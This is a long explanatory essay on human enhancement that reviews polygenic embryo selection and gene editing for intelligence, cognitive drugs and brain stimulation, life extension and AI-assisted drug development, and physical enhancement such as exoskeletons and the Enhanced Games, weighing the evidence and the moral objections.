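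Testing this directly would mean operating on healthy people, but brain-implant companies have so far worked only with people whose conditions are serious enough to justify the risk. In September 2025 Neuralink said it hoped to implant a healthy person by 2030, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025). Musk would consider this only after thousands of people have used the device for years with minimal risk. In June 2026, 26 people had one.

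## Raising intelligence through genes, drugs and brain stimulation

Prospective parents can already pay for help in having a more intelligent child. In September 2026, the American company Nucleus Genomics launched a model that scores embryos for intelligence. "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too," its founder, Kian Sadeghi, wrote at the launch. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company expects a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Genetic enhancement has one advantage over implants. People already differ widely in intelligence, partly because of their genes, so we know that better brains can exist. The hard part is finding out which genetic differences matter and getting them into a person.

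### How a polygenic score ranks embryos

Thousands of genetic variants, mostly places where people's DNA differs by a single letter, each shift intelligence by a tiny amount. Researchers look for them by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects:

score = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *βₘxₘ*

Here *x* is the number of copies of a variant that someone carries (0, 1 or 2), and *β* is the estimated effect of each copy.

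In *in vitro* fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory. A clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, a laboratory reads their DNA, and a company calculates the scores. The parents then decide which embryo to transfer to the womb. Nobody alters any embryo's DNA. The average benefit, compared with picking an embryo at random, is

expected gain = *i*(*n*) × *a* × *g*

where *i*(*n*) is the expected highest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The accuracy, *a*, is the correlation within a family between the embryos' scores and their true genetic values, meaning the IQs their genes would give them in an average environment. The last term, *g*, is the standard deviation of those genetic values among one couple's embryos.

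Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, set *g* at 7.5 IQ points. This follows if genes account for half the variance in IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15, and half of that genetic variance occurs between siblings. For ten embryos, *i* is 1.54, so a perfectly accurate score would gain about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). With an accuracy of 0.3, the gain is about 3.5 points.

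| Embryos | *i*(*n*) | Gain if *a* = 1 | Gain if *a* = 0.62 | Gain if *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.7 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15.1 | 7.3 |

Having more embryos to choose from soon adds little to the gain in intelligence, since going from ten to a thousand only about doubles it. A typical IVF cycle produces around five viable embryos, and some would not lead to a birth.

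### Why the estimates differ

Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 points were a ceiling, calculated before anyone had a useful genetic score for intelligence. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) tested a real score in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. They combined the DNA of pairs of adults to simulate ten embryos per couple, then ranked the embryos with a score that explained about 4 per cent of the variance in IQ. The top embryo was about 3 IQ points above the average of its batch, or 2.5 points with five embryos. These gains correspond to an accuracy of a little under 0.3 in the formula.

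Nucleus's headline figure of 14.3 IQ points is the difference between the best embryo and the worst, which parents would be unlikely to pick even without testing. The company estimates that the best embryo would score about 7 points above an average one if parents chose from ten embryos, and 5 points above if they chose from five. These gains are roughly double what Karavani and colleagues found and imply an accuracy of about 0.62.

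In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev estimated that choosing among ten embryos could ever raise IQ by at most 6 points. He started from a large study of siblings in which common genetic variants explained 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families. Nucleus reports 19 per cent, but it corrected for errors in the test and Gusev did not. Its data come from UK Biobank, a British health study whose reasoning test takes a few minutes, and people who take it twice often get rather different scores. If the test's reliability is about 0.6, as retests suggest, Nucleus's figure was about 11 per cent before the correction, which is below Gusev's 14. The gain from ten embryos would then be 5.5 points instead of 7.

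The correction is reasonable in principle, because errors in measuring other people's ability don't affect a child's ability. But the result then depends on an estimate of the test's reliability, and on the assumption that a short quiz of verbal and numerical puzzles measures the same thing as a full IQ test. Selection among ten embryos now seems able to gain perhaps 5 to 7 IQ points for couples of European ancestry, and less for most couples, who have fewer embryos. For comparison, Gusev notes that people's scores differ by 8 points on average when they retake an IQ test after a month.

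These are averages, and a particular couple could easily be disappointed. Karavani and colleagues calculated that if a score explained 15 per cent of the variance in IQ, average parents choosing from ten embryos could expect a child with an IQ of about 106. The child's actual IQ would probably fall between 88 and 125, with about a one in four chance of being below the population average. They also tested a score for height, which was far more accurate than any score for IQ, in 28 large families with grown-up children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

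All of these gains are predictions. According to City News Service's *Super babies?*, hundreds of children had been born after such screening by 2025, and the oldest are just over five. In September 2026 the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could identify the smartest embryo in a group, and the company said it would appeal. Nine months earlier, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening at all. The practice remains legal in the United States, while British law allows clinics to test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved.

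### Families, ancestry and other traits

A score that predicts IQ well among strangers usually predicts it less well among siblings. Suppose that parents who love reading tend to carry a certain variant, and that they fill their homes with books. The variant will be more common in children who do well on tests, even if it has no direct effect on their scores. Two embryos from the same couple would grow up with the same books, so the variant wouldn't help the parents choose between them. Ancestry can mislead in the same way. In Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, the sociologists Daphne Martschenko and Sam Trejo point out that people who are genetically alike also tend to live in the same regions and have similar incomes.

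The remedy is to check the score on pairs of siblings. Even Scott Alexander, who argues for embryo selection in *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, considers this essential for companies that sell comparisons between embryos from the same family. Nucleus says it used about 40,000 siblings. But Gusev describes an unexplained result from such family studies. In UK Biobank, variants that seemed to raise their carriers' IQ tended to go with lower IQ in the carriers' children who had not inherited them. He doubts that genes have opposite effects in parents and children, and suspects an unknown bias in the data.

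Scores are also less accurate in people whose ancestry differs from that of the people studied. Most variants in a score are only markers that sit near the variant that has the effect and are usually inherited with it. In another population, the marker and the causal variant may occur together less often. Nearly all the large studies have been of Europeans, so a couple from Nigeria or Korea would gain less from the same product at the same price.

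Parents who can see one score will usually want to see others. If they give equal weight to *k* unrelated traits, the gain in each falls to 1/√*k* of what they would get by selecting for that trait alone, so a couple who care equally about IQ and three other traits get half the IQ gain. Variants associated with higher IQ are also associated with somewhat higher risks of anorexia and autism, according to Carmi Lab, so selecting for IQ may slightly raise those risks. The added risk from a gain of a few IQ points should be small, but it would grow with the larger gains that some people hope for.

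### The case for going much further

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asks how to produce many humans who are very good at solving difficult problems, and urges wealthy donors to fund projects that would make this happen sooner. He compares the methods in a table he labels "made-up numbers", and the evidence doesn't support much more precise estimates.

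His main reason, which he sets out in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), is that more intelligent people would make it less likely that advanced AI destroys humanity. He accepts that he may be wrong and invites counterarguments. The obvious one is that very clever people might build dangerous AI faster than they learn to control it. His plan also depends on these people growing up in time.

Benson-Tilsen prefers methods with large effects. In *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, he says the key challenge is having a good reason to think a method raises general intelligence at all, and that a method that passes this test could probably be made to have a large effect. Genetic methods come closest to passing, but each of the three ways to give them large effects has its own problems.

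### Breeding in a dish

Shulman and Bostrom described a way to repeat embryo selection many times without waiting for anyone to grow up.

1. Scientists score a number of embryos and keep the best.
2. They extract stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which might take six months or less.
3. They combine the new eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. They repeat the cycle until the genetic changes are large enough, then transfer an embryo to a womb.

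If every round gained as much as the first, five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten would add 58 IQ points with a perfect genetic score, or 17 with an accuracy of 0.3. The real gain would be smaller, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation that selection depends on, and each reshuffling of DNA separates more of the score's markers from the variants that affect intelligence. The final embryo would also have a combination of variants that no living person has, so nobody could check the prediction against data. Shulman and Bostrom add that avoiding inbreeding would take many donors, so the child would be less closely related to the parents.

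The second step doesn't yet work in people. Japanese researchers turned mouse stem cells into eggs that produced healthy pups in 2016. In 2023, Katsuhiko Hayashi's team made eggs from the cells of male mice, but only seven of 630 embryos became pups. In 2025, scientists at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and fertilised them. About 9 per cent developed for six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Conception, a start-up backed by Sam Altman, is trying to turn blood cells into human eggs. According to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of the embryo-screening company Herasight regards laboratory-made eggs as a priority because even a single round of selection would benefit from more embryos.

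British law forbids the use of laboratory-made eggs or sperm in fertility treatment, and other countries' laws were often written before the idea existed. In an abstract quoted in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow called repeated embryo selection "in vitro eugenics" and noted that it would let scientists produce several human generations in a laboratory. From the second round on, every embryo, including the one that became a child, would have genetic parents who had never been born.

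### Editing embryos

Gene editing would write the desired variants into one embryo, avoiding the long search for a lucky combination. The first edited children were born in China in 2018, after the scientist He Jiankui tried to make them resistant to HIV. A court sent him to prison for three years. His tool, CRISPR/Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA, which can delete long stretches of it or damage whole chromosomes.

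In June 2026, Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported that they had edited human embryos with a gentler method, base editing, which changes one DNA letter into another without cutting through both strands. The team edited PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and the HBG genes, which control a fetal form of haemoglobin, sometimes all in the same embryo. Fanpage.it's *Prima modifica genetica di precisione di due geni in embrioni umani* reports that the team saw none of the large deletions that CRISPR/Cas9 causes, but did find some small unintended insertions and deletions. Embryos stopped developing when the team delivered the editor as RNA, but many grew normally when the team delivered it as a protein. Nearly 80 per cent of the embryos were mosaics, in which some cells had different edits from others, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). This is a serious problem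 because the few cells that a clinic tests may not match those that later form the brain.

Editing embryos for intelligence would take far more than a few changes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each edit added 0.2 IQ points, so that 100 edits would add 20, and that each had a 99 per cent chance of causing no damage. Only 37 per cent of embryos would then escape damage. Biologists also cannot yet say which of the variants in a genetic score for intelligence are causes and which are only markers. If three-quarters of the edited variants were only markers, the gain would fall to 5 points, which embryo selection can nearly match without editing.

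The company eGenesis made pigs with 69 edits as a source of organs for transplant. But 59 of those edits disabled copies of the same viral sequence, so one set of tools could find them all. The company also edited cells first, picked out good ones and cloned them, which nobody could ethically do to make children. Anomaly, whose company would gain from better methods, thinks that editing many variants at once "may be quite a few years away".

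Dozens of countries ban editing an embryo that will become a child. The United States bars federal funding for research on embryo editing, and Congress has stopped the drug regulator from considering any trial that would lead to a birth. Egli would use it only in very rare cases, such as when both parents have two copies of the same disease mutation and cannot otherwise have a healthy child. His critics point out that a company connected with the research presents it as part of a "genetic optimisation" business.

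### Editing adult brains

Editing the brain cells of adults would enhance people who already exist, without waiting for a child to grow up. Doctors can already edit cells in some parts of the body. In 2025 a baby with a potentially lethal disorder received a base editor designed for his own mutation (The Irish Times, *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions*, 2026). That treatment went to the liver, which readily absorbs the fatty particles that carry the editor, but most such particles cannot pass from the blood into the brain.

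Viruses can carry gene editors into the brain, at least in mice. A team at the Broad Institute used this method in mice infected with prions, misfolded proteins that destroy the brain. Base editing cut the animals' prion protein by more than 60 per cent, and they lived about 50 per cent longer. In people, surgeons have injected viruses carrying a working copy of a gene into the brains of children who lack one. But the immune system learns to attack these viruses, so a second dose may not work, and a virus has little room for the tools needed to make hundreds of edits.

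Even with better delivery, editing genes in adults might do little to raise intelligence. Many of the variants linked to intelligence probably act while the brain is forming, by influencing how neurons multiply and connect. Some must also affect how mature neurons communicate, but nobody knows how much of the total effect they account for, and no experiment has raised general intelligence in an adult animal by editing many genes at once. The law is less of an obstacle to editing adults than to editing embryos, because regulators treat editing in adults as a medicine. But a company would still have to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, which is difficult when the patient is healthy.

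### Drugs and stimulation

Drugs would be by far the simplest way to enhance people, if they worked well. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled experiments in which healthy adults took a single dose of a stimulant or a placebo and then did mental tests. They measured the difference in scores in units of standard deviation, so 0.2 would equal 3 points on an IQ scale.

| Drug | Overall effect | Largest effects |
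|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate (Ritalin) | 0.21 | Recall 0.43, sustained attention 0.42 |
| Modafinil | 0.12 | Updating of working memory 0.28 |
| Dextroamphetamine | None detected | None detected |

The gains are in particular skills and last only as long as the drug does, so Ritalin can't be said to raise IQ by 3 points. It may not even help with hard problems. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy people each of the three drugs and a placebo on different days, then asked them to fill a knapsack with the most valuable combination of items. On the drugs, they worked longer and tried more combinations, but their choices were less systematic and their results were no better. People who had done better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug. Stimulants seem to increase motivation more than ability, which fits their popularity among students who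 are tired or bored.

Electrical stimulation has a weaker record. In transcranial direct current stimulation, electrodes on the scalp pass a current of one or two milliamps through the head, which is meant to make neurons slightly more ready to fire. Jared Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled results for single sessions in healthy adults and found no significant effect in any of 59 analyses. Other researchers objected to how Horvath's team had grouped the experiments. But Jared Medina and Samuel Cason (2017) separately examined the positive results on thinking and on working memory, and found that the p-values followed the pattern one would expect if there were no effect. One likely reason is that too little of the current reaches the brain. Measurements on human cadavers from György Buzsáki's laboratory suggest that skin and skull divert about three-quarters of it.

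Alternating current, which researchers tune to the brain's own rhythms, looks more promising. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2023) pooled 102 studies and found modest to moderate improvements in several mental abilities, though the studies included older people and psychiatric patients as well as healthy young adults. Magnetic stimulation uses a coil to create currents inside the brain, so the skull doesn't get in the way. In a 2014 experiment, five daily sessions improved healthy adults' memory for pairs of faces and words, but a later team repeated the approach and found no improvement. Neither kind of stimulation has yet passed Benson-Tilsen's test, because better scores on one memory task give little reason to expect better reasoning in general.

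### Where AI helps

AI can speed up much of the laboratory work. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome predicts how changing a single DNA letter will alter the activity of nearby genes, which should help biologists tell the variants that affect a trait from those that are only correlated with it. Profluent used a language model trained on proteins to design a new gene editor, OpenCRISPR-1, which worked in human cells. Similar methods may produce viruses that are better at carrying gene editors into the brain.

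None of these tools can predict how intelligent a person will be from what a genetic variant does in a cell. Predicting intelligence takes data from people who have both given their DNA and taken a good intelligence test, and the largest datasets rely on short tests like UK Biobank's. Giving half a million people a longer test would probably improve polygenic scores more than a better algorithm would. Safety takes even longer to establish. A trial of an edited embryo has to last at least through childhood, and some harms might appear only in old age or in the next generation. Drugs and stimulation are quicker to test, but researchers still need months or years to find out whether a benefit lasts.

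### The moral objections

Some critics object that a child cannot consent to having her genes chosen. Defenders reply that no child consents to her genes or her upbringing, and that parents already shape both. Their reply is strongest for embryo selection. If her parents had chosen another embryo, a different child would have been born, so she can hardly complain that the choice left her worse off, provided her life is worth living. Selection doesn't enhance her either, since it doesn't raise her abilities above what they would have been. Editing, by contrast, can improve or injure a particular child, and she would have a real grievance if it went wrong.

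In *The Future of Human Nature*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried that a person who knows others designed her for a purpose may find it harder to see her life as her own. An ambitious upbringing can have the same effect, but a daughter can argue with her parents about piano lessons, whereas a genetic edit is made before she can object. How serious this is probably depends on what the parents expect in return for their money.

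Embryo selection is expensive. Nucleus advertised its service at $5,999 in 2025, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, and City News Service puts a full cycle of IVF, sequencing and selection at $50,000 to $200,000. Supporters say that new technologies start expensive and get cheaper, and that governments could pay for poorer families, as some already do for IVF. Lower prices and subsidies would not help families whose ancestry makes the scores less accurate. A gap of 5 IQ points between rich and poor children would be small compared with the effects of schools and homes, but repeated selection could make it enormous.

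A subsidy would not fix everything, because some benefits of enhancement depend on other people not having it. Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the screening company Genomic Prediction, has suggested that people would want a test that tripled their child's chance of getting into MIT. But MIT has a fixed number of places, so if every applicant's parents had used the test, nobody's chances would improve, and parents who would rather not screen their embryos might feel that they had to. Better medicines and discoveries, however, would also benefit people who were not enhanced. How much enhancement would help society depends on which kind of benefit is larger, and nobody has measured this.

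The history of eugenics shapes the debate over embryo selection. In the early twentieth century, governments sterilised people by force in the name of better breeding, and in Germany they went on to mass murder. Defenders of embryo selection say that eugenics was evil because it was coercive, and that parents who choose freely are doing the opposite. The philosopher Julian Savulescu goes further and argues that parents have a moral reason to select the child with the best prospects. But social pressure can limit parents' choices even without a law, and a subway campaign that urges people to "Have Your Best Baby" implies that some babies are worse. Disabled people have reason to fear that they will get less help once others see their condition as something their parents should have avoided.

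Anomaly says in *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?* that most parents weigh an embryo's predicted IQ against its risks of disease, rather than simply taking the one with the highest predicted IQ. If that remains true, embryo selection may prevent some illness and add even fewer IQ points than the formula allows.

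## Ageing, strength and artificial body parts

Physical gains are easier to measure than gains in intelligence because years of life and watts of power, unlike IQ scores, can be compared as ratios.

### What a longer life would take

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that an adult's risk of dying rises by roughly the same percentage with every year of age. If *m*(*t*) is the yearly risk of death at age *t*, Gompertz's law is

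*m*(*t*) = *α*eᵝᵗ

where *α* sets the general level of risk and *β* sets how fast it climbs. Flietner, Heidergott and colleagues (2025), in *A unifying theory of aging and mortality*, fitted the law to American men in 2010–2019 and got a *β* of about 0.085. At that rate the risk doubles every 8.2 years (ln 2 divided by 0.085). The fit is good from about the age of 40.

If a drug halved the risk of death at every age, a man of 68 would have the risk that a man of 60 has today. The same shift would apply at every age, so he could expect to live about eight years longer. A second halving would add another eight years. Raising the median lifespan from 81 to 150 in this way would require dividing the risk at every age by about 340.

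A treatment might instead slow the doubling. The table uses the same figures for American men and gives the age by which half of a group would have died if treatment began at 40 or 60.

| Effect of treatment | Begun at 40 | Begun at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 83 |
| Risk halved at every later age | 90 | 91 |
| Risk doubles every 16 years instead of every 8 | 108 | 93 |
| Risk stops rising | about 440 | 133 |

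Slowing the doubling of the risk of death brings most of its benefit years later. A man who starts at 40 gains 26 years, but one who starts at 60 gains only ten, little more than he would gain by halving his risk.

### Longevity escape velocity

In *Escape Velocity* (2004), the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey argued that medicine doesn't have to cure ageing all at once. If a treatment gave a woman of 60 another twenty healthy years, researchers would have those years to invent a better one for her. Supporters say people will reach "longevity escape velocity" when life expectancy rises by more than a year each year. Kurzweil expects this by about 2032.

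By Gompertz's law, life expectancy rises by a year when the risk of death at every age falls by about 8 per cent. To maintain escape velocity, medicine would have to achieve that reduction every year. At exactly that rate, a person's risk of death would stay the same as she aged, as in the last row of the table. That constant risk would still kill her eventually. In *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026) calculated that if everyone kept the risk of a 30-year-old in Switzerland, half would still be alive after 1,759 years.

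Recent progress has been far slower than that. *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, a 2024 paper by the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, used a much lower threshold than escape velocity, a rise in life expectancy of about 0.3 years per year. It found that improvements had slowed markedly since 1990 in the places where people live longest. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, Olshansky's team calculated that only 5.1 per cent of girls and 1.8 per cent of boys born now in those places would reach 100. They also estimated that death rates would have to fall by 9.5 per cent to raise men's life expectancy from 82 to 83, close to the 8 per cent that Gompertz's law gives, and by 20.3 per cent to raise women's from 88 to 89, more than twice what the law would suggest.

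*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, following people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. Among those born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. For those born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast rise is between 0.22 and 0.29 years, depending on which of six methods is used. More than half of the slowdown came from children under five, whose death rates are now too low to fall much further. Those deaths are already on record, so better treatment of old people cannot reverse that part of the slowdown.

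De Grey accepted Olshansky's data but objected to the title. He thinks the study shows that large gains will require breakthroughs against ageing, but gives no reason to call those breakthroughs implausible. Olshansky and colleagues wrote that their limits were not "brick walls". The biologist Steven Austad, who bet Olshansky in 2000 that someone already alive would reach 150, said the study had not changed his mind. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* cites a precedent from the 1960s, when many experts thought that death rates had little further to fall. Better prevention and treatment of heart disease then proved them wrong.

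De Grey is right about what the data can show, but he needs a much larger breakthrough than the one in heart disease, which only kept life expectancy rising at a fraction of a year per year. Escape velocity would require several times that rate, and nearly all of the gain would have to come from people who are already old. The extra years may also be unhealthy. According to *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, life expectancy in the United States rose by 4.5 years for men and 2.4 for women between 1990 and 2016, but people spent between a quarter and a third of the added time in poor health.

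### Where AI shortens drug development

Most people who expect a breakthrough soon expect it to come from AI. A new drug goes through several stages, and AI helps much more with the early ones. The times below are rough and vary a lot between drugs.

| Stage | Usual time | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target, usually a protein involved in the disease | 1–2 years | Ranks thousands of candidates from genetic data and published papers |
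| Designing a molecule that acts on the target | 2–4 years | Proposes molecules and predicts which are worth making |
| Tests in cells and animals | 1–2 years | Predicts some side effects, but animals must still take the drug |
| Phase 1, safety in a few dozen people | 1–2 years | Little effect on the length |
| Phase 2, first signs that it works | 2–3 years | Helps choose patients and doses |
| Phase 3, proof in hundreds or thousands | 2–4 years | Helps find patients, but cannot hurry the disease |
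| Review by a regulator | About 1 year | Speeds up the paperwork |

The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the whole process, just as a slow brain limits the overall speed when it is joined to a fast machine. If a drug takes 12 years to develop and AI reduces the first four to nothing, the other eight remain, so development is only one and a half times as fast.

AI could help more by picking drugs that work, since about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) reviewed the early record of AI-discovered drugs in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* Of the 24 that had finished Phase 1, 21 succeeded, well above the industry average. Only four of ten succeeded in Phase 2, which is about average. The samples are small, but the pattern is plausible. AI has become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but Phase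 2 tests whether a drug treats the disease, which depends on biologists having understood it.

Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, has gone further in development than any other drug created with generative AI. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. According to the company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), its PandaOmics program searched biological data for a target and identified TNIK, a protein that nobody had linked to fibrosis. Another program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to block TNIK, and chemists made and tested the most promising ones. Getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months, instead of the usual several years.

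In Phase 2, 71 Chinese patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more on average at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. Existing drugs only slow the decline, so an improvement would be important. But the patients were split into four groups, so each average comes from fewer than twenty people, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years.

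On 9 September 2026 a hospital in Beijing gave the first Phase 3 patient a dose of rentosertib. The trial is to enrol 320 people at 47 Chinese centres and treat each of them for 52 weeks. Its lead investigator, quoted by Insilico Medicine (2026), expects approval three to four years after Phase 3 began if all goes well. The first volunteers took the drug in late 2021, so on that schedule testing it in people will have taken about eight years, several times as long as designing it.

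Insilico also reports that the drug lowered patients' "biological age" on six ageing clocks, which are formulas that estimate age from measurements of the body. But a patient's reading might fall simply because her lungs had improved, and nobody yet knows whether a treatment that lowers the reading also lengthens life.

### Could AI compress a century of biology?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known prediction about AI and medicine in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects that once AI is better than Nobel prize winners in most fields, and millions of copies can work at once, biologists will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. His main argument is that most progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR and genome sequencing. The same talented people often make several of them, which suggests that a shortage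 of talent holds the field back.

Amodei concedes that progress needs more than intelligence. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, good data may not exist, and the law requires trials, so he predicts a tenfold acceleration rather than a thousandfold one. He thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so detecting any benefit takes many patients and years. When a treatment works very well, as the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 did, testing can take months.

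This is a good argument for some treatments for ageing and a poor one for others. Suppose researchers gave a drug to 5,000 American men aged 60 and a placebo to 5,000 more. If the drug halved the risk of death, they would see about 25 deaths in the drug group and 50 in the placebo group within a year, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If the drug instead made the risk double every 16 years rather than every 8, they would see about 260 deaths against 290 after five years, which could easily be due to chance, and they would need seven or eight years to get a clear result. Yet this kind of drug would do the most for people who started young.

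Amodei also suggests that lifespan could double to 150. He calls this "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But much of that rise came from saving infants and children, as Andrade and colleagues found for the generations they studied, and a country can make that gain only once. Doubling life expectancy again would require older adults' risk of death to fall several hundredfold or stop rising with age.

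Niko McCarty, a biologist and science writer, replied to Amodei in *Levers for Biological Progress* that the compression would take much faster experiments and better data, as well as cleverer scientists. The record since then supports him. AI has advanced at least as fast as Amodei hoped, but the leading drug from generative AI will spend the rest of the decade in trials and review. A compressed century of biology remains possible in the laboratory, but patients would receive the results some years later.

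### Making old cells young

Every cell in a person's body has nearly the same DNA. A nerve cell differs from a skin cell because chemical marks on the DNA, called the epigenome, control which genes each cell uses. These marks become disordered with age. David Sinclair, a geneticist at Harvard, believes that this disorder is a major cause of ageing and that cells keep enough information to reverse it.

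In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Full reprogramming inside a living body would be disastrous, because the cells would lose their specialised functions and could form tumours. In partial reprogramming, researchers switch the genes on only temporarily, so a cell becomes younger but remains the same type of cell. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* explains that researchers often leave out one of the four genes, c-MYC, because of its links to cancer.

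Sinclair's laboratory reported in 2020 that the other three genes regrew damaged optic nerves in mice and restored some of the sight lost to glaucoma and old age. Later experiments found benefits in monkeys with damaged optic nerves. In 2024 Carolina Macip and colleagues gave the three genes to very old mice through the bloodstream, and the animals' median remaining life rose by 109 per cent. Mice of that age had only about nine weeks left, so they gained roughly ten weeks on a life of two and a half years.

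Human trials began in June 2026, when Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, treated its first patient for glaucoma. A doctor injects a harmless virus carrying the three genes into one eye. The patient then takes an antibiotic for eight weeks. NDTV's *Sci-Fi Becomes Reality* (2026) describes this antibiotic as the chemical "on switch" for the genes. If something goes wrong, the doctor can stop the antibiotic, and the harm should stay in the eye.

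Life Biosciences (2026) announced results for three patients in October. None had a serious side effect in the 56 days. Two of them could detect spots of light about two and a half times as faint as before, an improvement of more than 4 decibels, at 28 per cent or more of the points in a standard visual field test. The trial has no placebo group, and people often do better on this test with practice. The safety board has allowed the company to triple the dose. About 18 people will take part in the trial, too few to show how often the treatment would cause cancer.

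A treatment that fully rejuvenated an eye would still be far from rejuvenating a whole person. Reprogramming also doesn't repair the DNA mutations that build up throughout life. Efimov and colleagues modelled what would happen if medicine removed every cause of ageing except these mutations, and estimated a median lifespan of 146 to 194 years. In their model, the liver lasts for thousands of years because its cells divide and replace those that die. Neurons and heart muscle cells rarely divide, so the brain and heart fail first. The model relies on guesses about how many mutations a cell can survive. If it is roughly right, Sinclair's approach could at best double human lifespan, and going further would require new cells or new organs.

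### Exoskeletons, artificial legs and steroids

People have been making themselves stronger for much longer than they have been trying to reverse ageing, and the gains in strength are better measured. An exoskeleton is a wearable frame with motors that add force at the joints. Patrick Slade and colleagues (2022) built one for the ankles that learns how to help its wearer from the way she moves. It augments healthy people. In ordinary outdoor walking, they went 9 per cent faster and used 17 per cent less energy over the same distance than in normal shoes, which is about as much relief as taking off a heavy rucksack.

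Powered artificial legs have so far brought people's walking back towards normal. In 2024, Hyungeun Song and colleagues at MIT tested a leg controlled by signals from the wearer's remaining muscles. At top speed, seven people who had had surgery to preserve those signals walked 41 per cent faster than seven who had not, and about as fast as people with two natural legs. A motor could in principle push harder than a calf muscle, but the rest of the body would have to withstand the force.

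Drugs can take healthy people beyond their normal physical abilities. In a 1996 trial by Shalender Bhasin and colleagues, men who trained for ten weeks on large doses of testosterone added about 22 kg to their bench press, compared with about 10 kg for men who trained on a placebo. The men were ordinary people with plenty of room to improve. The Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas in May 2026, gave some idea of what the same drugs do for elite athletes.

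The organisers of the Enhanced Games allowed 42 swimmers, sprinters and weightlifters to take performance drugs under medical supervision. Enhanced (2026), the company behind the event, said that 91 per cent of the athletes in its drug trial used testosterone and 79 per cent used human growth hormone. It offered $1 million for beating a world record. One athlete did so, the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev, who swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, against a record of 20.88. According to Reason's *The Enhanced Games Proved Enhancement Works But Youth Works Better* (2026), 13 athletes set 21 personal bests, on average more than six years after their previous ones.

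Gkolomeev was 32 and had improved on his official best by 2.9 per cent, so the drugs may have more than offset his age. Deutschlandfunk's *Enhanced Games* (2026) points out that competitors could also wear swimsuits that other competitions ban. In other events the drugs had little apparent effect. Mata's *Enhanced Games 2026* (2026) lists the winning time in the men's 100 metres as 9.97 seconds, far behind Usain Bolt's 9.58, and the winner, Fred Kerley, said that he had taken no drugs. The athletes who took the drugs had done so for only about two or three months, and some may have used them secretly in earlier years, which would make the gains look smaller. Still, the drugs seem to improve performance by a few per cent in athletes who are already near the human limit.

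### The excavator and the robot

A labourer can sustain about 75 watts of useful work through a working day. An elite cyclist can produce perhaps 400 watts for an hour, so training and exceptional genes together increase output about fivefold. An ordinary 20-tonne excavator's engine produces around 117,000 watts, some 1,500 times the labourer's output, and the engines of the largest mining shovels produce about 45,000 times his output. No drug or exoskeleton comes close to these figures, because muscle, bone and tendon limit anything that works through the body.

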